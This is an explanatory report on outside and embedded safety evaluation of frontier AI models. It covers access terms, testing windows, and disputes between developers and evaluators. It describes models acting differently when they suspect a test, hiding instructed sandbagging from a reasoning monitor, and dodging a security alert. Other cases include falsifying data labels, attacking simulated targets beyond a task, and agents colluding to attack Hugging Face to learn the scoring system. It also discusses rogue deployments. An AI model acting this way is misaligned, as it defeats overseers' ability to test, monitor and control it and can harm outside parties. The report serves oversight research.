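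AISI also counted how often models said, unprompted, that they might be being tested. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent of cases when it could reason first and 12.7 per cent when it could not. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 36.3 and 26.5 per cent. GPT-5 never did, but that may be because AISI had no access to its reasoning and the model writes little while using tools.

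AISI found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers checked a subset and judged them all false alarms. The two newer Claude models often refused the tasks, and a refusal doesn't show what a model would do if it accepted. Souly and colleagues call the results initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage, but acknowledge that they might have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident it won't be caught.

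Counting a model's remarks about being tested gives only a minimum estimate of how often it is aware of a test. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and says the model does not always verbalize it. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did.

With white-box access, testers can investigate whether a model is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested and reran its behavioural audits. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Results on other tests changed little. The experiment could have underestimated the effect, because the suppression seems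 to have reduced what the model said about tests more than its unspoken awareness of them.

The increase may have occurred because Opus 4.6 behaves worse when it believes a situation is real. Alternatively, the model may use suspicion of a test to recognise attempts at misuse, in which case Anthropic disabled something that would also protect the model in ordinary use. An outsider who can only query the model can make the tests more realistic but can't run this experiment.

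### From planted properties to those that arise in training

Experiments with planted properties are good at exposing methods that don't work. If a method misses a planted behaviour or flags a model like Yew, a developer should not use it to support a claim that its model has no hidden objective. Success in these experiments is weaker evidence of how a method will perform on real models.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal representations, in ways researchers can often interpret. An objective that developed gradually over all of training might be more diffuse. But planted behaviours may also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers to underperform without having to plan, while a model that had to reason about its strategy might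 reveal it in writing.

Planted deception may also be the wrong kind to test detectors on. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes deception by reflex, such as an opossum playing dead, from deception that depends on what the deceiver thinks another party believes, such as a poker player's bluff. The second kind is more dangerous in an AI model, because a model capable of it could adapt to the tests. But a model trained to give wrong answers when it sees a certain cue may be closer to the first kind, and a detector that catches one kind could miss the other.

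Researchers cannot avoid this problem just by telling a model to deceive, because it may treat the instruction as a request to role-play, or even come to believe what it was told. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to persuade the model otherwise. They suspect the instruction had changed its beliefs about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was in a sense honest, and a deception probe should not flag it.

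Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors developed on simple examples work on strategic deception, because researchers lack examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. A model's written reasoning can provide some labels, but only when it includes an explicit intention to deceive. Apparent deception in ordinary use is more natural, but often has an innocent explanation. A company would need better evidence than this before stopping a release because of a probe.

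For the same reason, no auditing game has yet produced a miss rate that a developer could use in a safety case. In AuditBench, the agent's average success across tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, and the types differed only in how the researchers had trained them. Suppose an auditor thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a model was hiding something, then found nothing. The auditor's estimate would fall to about 5 per cent for the easiest type and only about 8 per cent for the hardest, even if the audit never produced false accusations. Nobody knows which type a model would resemble if it developed a hidden objective in training without researchers planting one.

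## What outside evaluators receive in routine pre-release testing

Outsiders who test a real model before its release usually have less access than the auditors in the sandbagging game, who had the models' weights. Most published records since 2024 describe evaluators who queried an unreleased model for three days to three weeks. Some could also read its written reasoning, but they often had no access to its internals.

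### A yardstick for access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) divides access into three dimensions: the model, information about it, and time. Model access ranges from none before release to full white-box access. Information can include the training data, the developer's own test results, the planned deployment, and details of the safeguards. Time ranges from none to more than 20 business days. An evaluator can have extensive access on one dimension and little on another.

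The paper then proposes three levels of access. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a release with a significant jump in capability. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, which might suit a step-change in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluators' results.

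The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. *Expanding External Access* matches these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3, in that order. This is the paper's own interpretation, since the Code does not specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. If it is right, a developer could provide only black-box access and minimal information (AL1), call it best practice, and reasonably argue that it was appropriate.

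The texts are more definite about time than about technical access. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, says 20 business days are often necessary for a substantially new system. AEF-1 requires only that technical access be "sufficient" to assess the characteristics under evaluation. Nobody has established what would be sufficient, so an evaluator looking for a hidden objective could cite that wording to ask for activations, and a developer could cite it to refuse.

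### Who tested GPT-6 Astra, and with what

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It was the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning roughly that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by five named outside organisations and four unnamed red-teaming organisations.

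| Evaluator and subject | Time | Version tested | Written reasoning | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: deception and sabotage | 3 days | Near-final | Visible for 2 of the 3 days | Not given |
| UK AISI: alignment and ease of monitoring | "Limited", no figure | Not given | Raw reasoning | Not given |
| SecureBio: biology | Not given | Pre-release, "helpful-only" (does not refuse), and two with safeguards | Not given | Not given |
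| Irregular: cyberattacks | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Gray Swan: malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | Not given | Safeguards on | Not given | Not given |
| Four unnamed organisations: jailbreaks | Not given | Safeguards on | Not given | Which stage of the safeguards blocked an attempt |

OpenAI does not report giving any of these evaluators access to activations, gradients or fine-tuning, and does not mention whether they may publish their own findings. It did share detailed biological threat scenarios with some unnamed trusted outsiders. Any of the evaluators may have received more than the card records, but a reader has no way to find out.

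The model access in the table is AL1, because *Expanding External Access* counts both written reasoning and helpful-only versions as black-box access. OpenAI calls the red-teaming organisations' access "grey-box", meaning that they received feedback from the safeguards, not that they could see inside the model. Astra is the kind of model for which the paper suggests AL2 or AL3, since OpenAI calls it a significant step up in cyber capability.

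AISI measured abilities that might help Astra evade a monitor that reads its reasoning. It estimated, for example, that Astra can solve maths problems with a time horizon of about 31 minutes without writing down any reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI didn't have time to finish testing Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra can evade monitors in practice. OpenAI ran such tests itself. When it told Astra to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems without being noticed, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the alert that would page the security team. The card contains no outside check of that result.

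Apollo had three days to test Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and so little time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. It could not compare this awareness with GPT-5.6 Sol's because it had not had access to that model's reasoning, although it had been able to read GPT-5.5's. A developer can therefore give an evaluator less access to one model and restore it for the next.

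OpenAI's biology results show why evaluators want a "helpful-only" version of a model, one that does not refuse requests. On 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, Astra scored 63 per cent, below OpenAI's warning threshold of 80 per cent. It had refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90 per cent. Astra's real ability probably lies between these figures, but someone with only the ordinary version could not tell whether it was above the threshold. SecureBio had a helpful-only version for some of its tests, but its scores for biological knowledge came from a version that could still refuse.

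The jailbreak tests allow a comparison between insiders and outsiders. OpenAI's own testers could read Astra's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, neither of which is available through its external interfaces. They found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing cyberattacks, and OpenAI then added protections. The four outside organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The comparison is only rough because OpenAI's testers also had far more computing power than most outsiders could afford, and OpenAI doesn't report whether its testers' jailbreaks would have met the same criteria. But the company says the privileged access made weaknesses easier to find.

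Some evaluators could see little beyond Astra's outputs except its written reasoning, which is also becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberately wrong answers, but it caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Merely telling Astra about the monitor did not have the same effect on this test, so the experiment shows that Astra can hide sandbagging when instructed to, but not that it tends to do so. Still, an evaluator who finds nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning has weaker grounds than before for ruling out sandbagging.

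### How long evaluators have had since 2024

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, is a useful baseline for routine testing. *Expanding External Access* reports that Apollo and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate it, and Anthropic acknowledged giving them fairly short notice. The blogger miclchen collected this and other published testing periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries may contain errors. The table adds Astra to miclchen's list.

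| Model | Release | Evaluator | Reported window |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
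| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days |

None of these windows clearly reaches 20 business days. GPT-5 came closest. METR received a first version four weeks before the release, but its evaluation took three weeks and it may not have kept access until the release. The two shortest windows are both from 2026, but they don't show a clear trend because the evaluators were doing different work and developers often don't disclose the duration. OpenAI's outside red-teamers seem to have had longer access to versions of GPT-4o, about two and a half months before its release in May 2024.

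Evaluators' access to information has improved more than the time they get for testing. *Expanding External Access* noted in January 2026 that access to written reasoning had improved in recent evaluations, though inconsistently. Developers have also published evaluators' doubts about their results. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time, and Anthropic reported this in the system card. For Astra, Apollo provided figures but warned against drawing strong conclusions from them. These disclosures give readers little help in judging whether either model is safe, but at least the card doesn't present a rushed test as having found no problems.

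### What the published record leaves out

Pre-release access is unusual. In their January 2026 survey of the field, Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. When developers share more, they usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator and seldom publish its terms. Developers can also substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether its findings are published. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels.

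The public often learns about an outside assessment from the developer. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that METR's external testing of Claude Mythos 5 was "consistent with" its own conclusion that the model remained well below the company's engineers at AI research. In July it reported that AISI had tested Claude Opus 5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Such statements show that an outsider took part, but to weigh the outsider's agreement, readers also need to know what the outsider could have found if the developer had been wrong.

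Developers can also revise the cards after release. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, including that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It recorded the change in a public log, which is good practice, but people who made decisions on launch day had relied on the earlier text.

The biggest omission is evaluators who never got access. A developer has no reason to mention an organisation it turned away, and the organisation may keep quiet in the hope of getting access next time. The table includes only disclosed windows for evaluators who had access, so it can't be used to estimate how often developers refuse. Astra may also be unrepresentative because OpenAI had more reason than usual to invite outside scrutiny of its first Critical model.

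### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026), written with Brundage's organisation AVERI, argues that outsiders may soon be unable to check claims about loss of control without deeper access. It predicts that more capable models will be better at hiding that they have recognised a test, and recommends that evaluators assume this awareness affects every black-box result, even if the model never mentions it.

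Apollo's first piece of evidence is the experiment in which it and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning to remove or add remarks about being tested. Removing them raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and adding them lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. This is good evidence that awareness of tests changes behaviour. But the experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary queries do not allow. It did not require reading the model's activations, so by itself it supports giving evaluators more control over the text.

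The evidence for giving evaluators access to activations comes mainly from Anthropic. In tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used white-box tools and found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8 per cent. An evaluator who could read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of these cases. The 6.5 per cent figure is an estimate, because a tool that interprets activations can be wrong, and outsiders without the same access cannot check it.

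Apollo Research asks that outside evaluators receive at least the model's raw reasoning, fine-tuning access, activations, relevant tools, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress its model's internal awareness of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, they should have whatever access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary or that an alternative would work as well.

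This last request is the easiest to defend, because outsiders can hardly check a finding if they can't use the method that produced it. AISI's tests of Astra show where suppression might help. The tests set difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the challenge and attacked simulated outside targets, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. But Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation, and AISI couldn't tell how far this explained its behaviour. One way to find out would be to suppress the suspicion and rerun the test.

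Apollo has less support for its claim that activations are harder to disguise through training than outputs. It reports no measurements of this, and the auditing games gave mixed evidence about how useful activations are to an auditor. Apollo is also one of the evaluators that would gain the access it recommends.

OpenAI concluded from its tests of Astra that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning. It is investigating monitors that use activations, but does not say in the card that outsiders would be able to use them.

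Apollo wants officials to clarify that "state of the art" access under the EU's Code includes white-box access for evaluations of loss of control. *Expanding External Access* applies the same phrase to grey-box access, so two groups that both favour deeper access disagree about what the Code means. Apollo also notes that the Code's description of adequate access for in-house evaluators includes activations and gradients where appropriate. The figure of 20 business days comes from the same appendix, so outside evaluators may have a weaker claim to it.

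### The developers' case for limits

*Expanding External Access* lists several reasons for developers to limit access, although it concludes that they can probably manage the risks. One is that secrets could be stolen. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone who can see a model's output probabilities can work out details of its size and architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. *Expanding External Access* considers it unlikely, however, that an evaluator would leak what it learned.

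A developer could reduce the risk further by letting evaluators run their analyses through a controlled interface instead of giving them the weights. It could also issue temporary accounts, log everything an evaluator opens, and provide reading rooms on its premises, as other industries already do. Apollo agrees that white-box access can be secure, but acknowledges that researchers still have to work out the technical details of the infrastructure. Until they do, a developer can reasonably object to some, but not all, kinds of access.

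Misuse is a stronger objection for a model like Astra. An evaluator with a helpful-only version could use it to plan a cyberattack, or someone could steal it from the evaluator. Even honest testing can produce dangerous material. Irregular, one of Astra's outside evaluators, used the model to find previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, and then had to disclose them responsibly. The model could also do damage on its own during a test. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, after which OpenAI encrypted its copies of Astra and at first restricted even its own staff's use of the model.

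But the misuse objection applies mainly to versions without refusals and to fine-tuning, which can remove refusals. It is much weaker against letting an evaluator read activations while the ordinary safeguards stay on. OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of Astra but reported no access to activations for anyone, so the risk of misuse alone does not explain what access evaluators get. The protection of trade secrets or the lack of a ready-made interface may explain it better.

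Evaluations also take up staff time, because someone has to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise. *Expanding External Access* recommends standard terms and one staff member to coordinate each evaluation, but does not estimate how much staff time this takes. Testing can also delay a release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so a test of 20 business days that began only when the model was finished would have taken up four of those weeks. A developer can avoid most of the delay by giving evaluators an early version, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. That version may differ from the one released, so evaluators also need at least a short second look at the final model.

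Companies already undergo outside assessments that no law requires, which suggests that they find a few days of mostly black-box testing worthwhile. The paper also argues from this that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the costs, but that doesn't follow, because a company could welcome the short test and still lose more than it gained from a month of white-box work. The public might gain from the longer test even if the company did not, which is a reason to require it rather than expect companies to volunteer.

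These objections don't apply to publishing the terms of access. A developer could report how many days each evaluator had, which version they tested, what they could see and whether they were free to publish, without revealing anything useful to a thief or a competitor. OpenAI reported the number of days for only one of Astra's evaluators.

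## Evaluators working inside the companies in 2026

In 2026 a few outside evaluators, usually called embedded evaluators, began to work inside AI companies for days or months at a time, with access to internal records and staff as well as models. The arrangement suits questions that a week of querying a model before release cannot answer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside a company long before release, and that the risk depends partly on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model. Apollo argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

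By August, METR had completed two investigations based on internal records. Most of the agreements that followed in October and November had produced no findings by the end of November, so they can be judged mainly by their terms.

### METR's study of four companies

In its first investigation, METR examined whether the AI agents that companies use internally could escape the companies' control. The investigation covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* focuses on "rogue deployments", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For instance, an agent might launch copies of itself on the company's computers, labelled as an ordinary experiment.

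Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. It also gave METR non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR combined this with published sources and its own tests of public models. It then sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

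METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them. The second conclusion applied to one month, and METR warned against relying on it for long. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

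The companies could not veto the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company decided which of its non-public information the report could include, and could redact or anonymise the rest. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also leave without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

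METR also disclosed that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A careful evaluator would leave out claims it couldn't solidly defend anyway. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss, because a regulator would want to know which company had the weakest safeguards. METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

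The study went further than METR's reviews of documents. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator can use such material to find gaps in an argument, but has to trust the company about much of the factual basis for it. METR staff, in one case with a colleague from the non-profit Redwood Research, have also spent weeks testing companies' internal monitoring and found new weaknesses in it.

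### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

The second investigation concerned a single incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher went to OpenAI to study how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. They originally had two days, but the work grew to six days over three visits, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

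If the investigators had kept to the original two days, they would have had to write their report from incomplete records. The published accounts do not show that OpenAI withheld the transcripts deliberately. But the episode shows why an evaluator needs the right to come back, since it takes time to notice what is missing from a set of records.

METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the evaluation's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. Nobody could have learned this by querying the finished model, because the evidence was in the agents' messages and reasoning during the attack.

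Three people could not read all of it. If each had worked eight hours a day for all six days, they would have had to read about eight messages or files a minute. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and that the field lacks good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

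The problem is a lack of methods as much as a lack of access. A human investigator can check the messages an AI reader flags, but has no easy way to find those it wrongly passed over among the other 70,000. People could estimate how much the AI reader misses by reading a random sample of the unflagged messages, but this would work poorly if the whole case depended on two or three messages.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They praised the access they eventually received. They also disclosed that their drafting and redaction decisions were shaped by a worry about deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident.

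### The negotiations over publication

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters then reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, one of whom said Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October.

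The companies feared that evaluators would leak trade secrets to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But evaluators need some commercially valuable secrets as evidence, such as how a company trains its model, to judge whether the training rewarded deception.

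Anthropic replied that Reuters had not accurately described all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators until it had a working relationship with them. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Both replies are compatible with much of what Reuters reported, because a company can give up approval of the text and still remove the evidence for a conclusion.

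In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that set out minimum conditions for evaluators: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's account of how it edited its two reports supports her claim.

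### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. The company is developing three tiers of access, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Those in the third also get access like an employee's, with publishing rights similar to the second tier's.

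METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its employees have desks and computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams. The topics they examine include the level of risk, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to the French technology site Clubic. Anthropic cannot veto the findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

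Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture are off limits. The first two exclusions probably matter little for judging whether a model is dangerous. Architecture could matter more if, for example, a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would weaken any monitor that reads the reasoning. Anthropic worries that the evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's team also must not share what it learns with other METR researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

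By early November, METR had published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it had not listed a report from the embedded team on what the team found with its new access. The team's terms are the best any company has announced, but outsiders cannot yet tell how often Anthropic will redact or how METR will respond.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the same August report, and Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic is also preparing work with Faculty, the AI business that Accenture bought this year, on simulated attacks, alignment tests and safeguards. It has begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Newer partners start with less access and less freedom to publish while they show that they can keep secrets and do the work.

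An outside evaluator's freedom to publish therefore depends on how much Anthropic trusts it. There is a reasonable case for starting cautiously with an organisation that has never handled such secrets. But the first tier also lets Anthropic block a damaging report from an evaluator it doesn't yet trust, which may be the evaluator most willing to criticise the company.

### OpenAI's four agreements

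On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cool-off periods. The terms quoted by thezvi and those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that the agreements differ widely.

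| Assessor | Question | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Six people, four months | At first, selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
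| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Not given | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records for that run | Not given |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety-case documents | Transluce controls its report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
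| Goodfire | What do model internals reveal during training? | Not given | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model from partway through training.)

Goodfire's agreement is the only one that centres on a model's internals. It is also the only one intended mainly to help OpenAI's own staff, who will use the findings to debug training. The other three assessors will rely largely on transcripts, records and queries.

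Transluce has published the most detailed terms. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

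The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's deception tests work on released models but fail on a stronger internal one, the finding will reach the committee but not the public. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

### What Apollo's four claims would require

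Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI follows this design, with four claims that need different evidence. All four concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

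1. *Training did not incentivise subversion.* Apollo would need to see how the scoring systems work and which attempts they rewarded. One rewarded attempt to disable a monitor would refute the claim. To support it, Apollo could read 3,000 randomly chosen attempts. If none was both subversive and rewarded, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that such attempts made up less than about 0.1 per cent of the total, assuming that its readers can recognise subversion. In a run of ten million attempts, that would still leave room for 10,000. Apollo would also need checkpoints, to see whether the model's tendencies changed during training. Its earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses.

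2. *Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.* To show that the tests are strong, Apollo would need a positive control, here a model known to subvert its controls, and some way to keep the models from recognising the tests.

3. *Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.* Here Apollo would need logs of internal use and some assurance that they are complete. Behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have already flagged is a useful start, but it excludes whatever the monitors missed. Apollo would have to sample unflagged activity too, and to find out from staff whether any uses of the models go unrecorded.

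4. *Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.* No record of past behaviour can settle this, since it concerns what would happen if a model tried. Apollo could instruct or train models to subvert their controls and measure how often the monitors notice. In OpenAI's own experiment, a monitor missed most of the sandbagging that the company had told Astra to hide. Sandbagging on a test is not quite the same as subversion, but the result makes the broad version of this claim hard to believe for Astra.

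The third claim depends partly on the fourth, because if subversive reasoning is hard to detect, clean logs of internal use are weak evidence that models did not attempt subversion. Apollo will report first on training incentives and then on the other three claims together, so it should be able to account for this dependence in its second report.

Some of the terms could limit what Apollo can learn and publish. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection" and will choose which employees Apollo can interview. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and the logs are unclear, Apollo can report only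 that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions. The rule does stop an evaluator from publishing a half-remembered remark as fact. OpenAI also cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

### Employee-like access, as promised and as agreed

In September, Altman pledged "employee-like access" for evaluators. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that. This is strong evidence because Transluce chose to accept the terms and has no obvious reason to understate the access they give.

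In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. A list of approved contacts makes that less likely.

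OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, says it is giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI also presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessments may well satisfy the accord, whose commitments are much less demanding than what Altman asked for.

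METR's October proposals set a more detailed standard. METR wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it ideally wanted "codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee" studying similar questions would have, including training code. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes fairly close but excludes architecture. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce are open about limits, as METR wanted, but approved contacts are a poor substitute for private interviews. OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's work there is less expansive than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed.

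In September, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) recommended in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that assessments be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter, and cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of models. OpenAI's first phase consists of separate pilots, mostly on alignment and monitoring. thezvi approves of the four assessors chosen but notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Illinois will require auditors to check this from 2028, and an embedded evaluator with access to staff and records would be well placed to do so.

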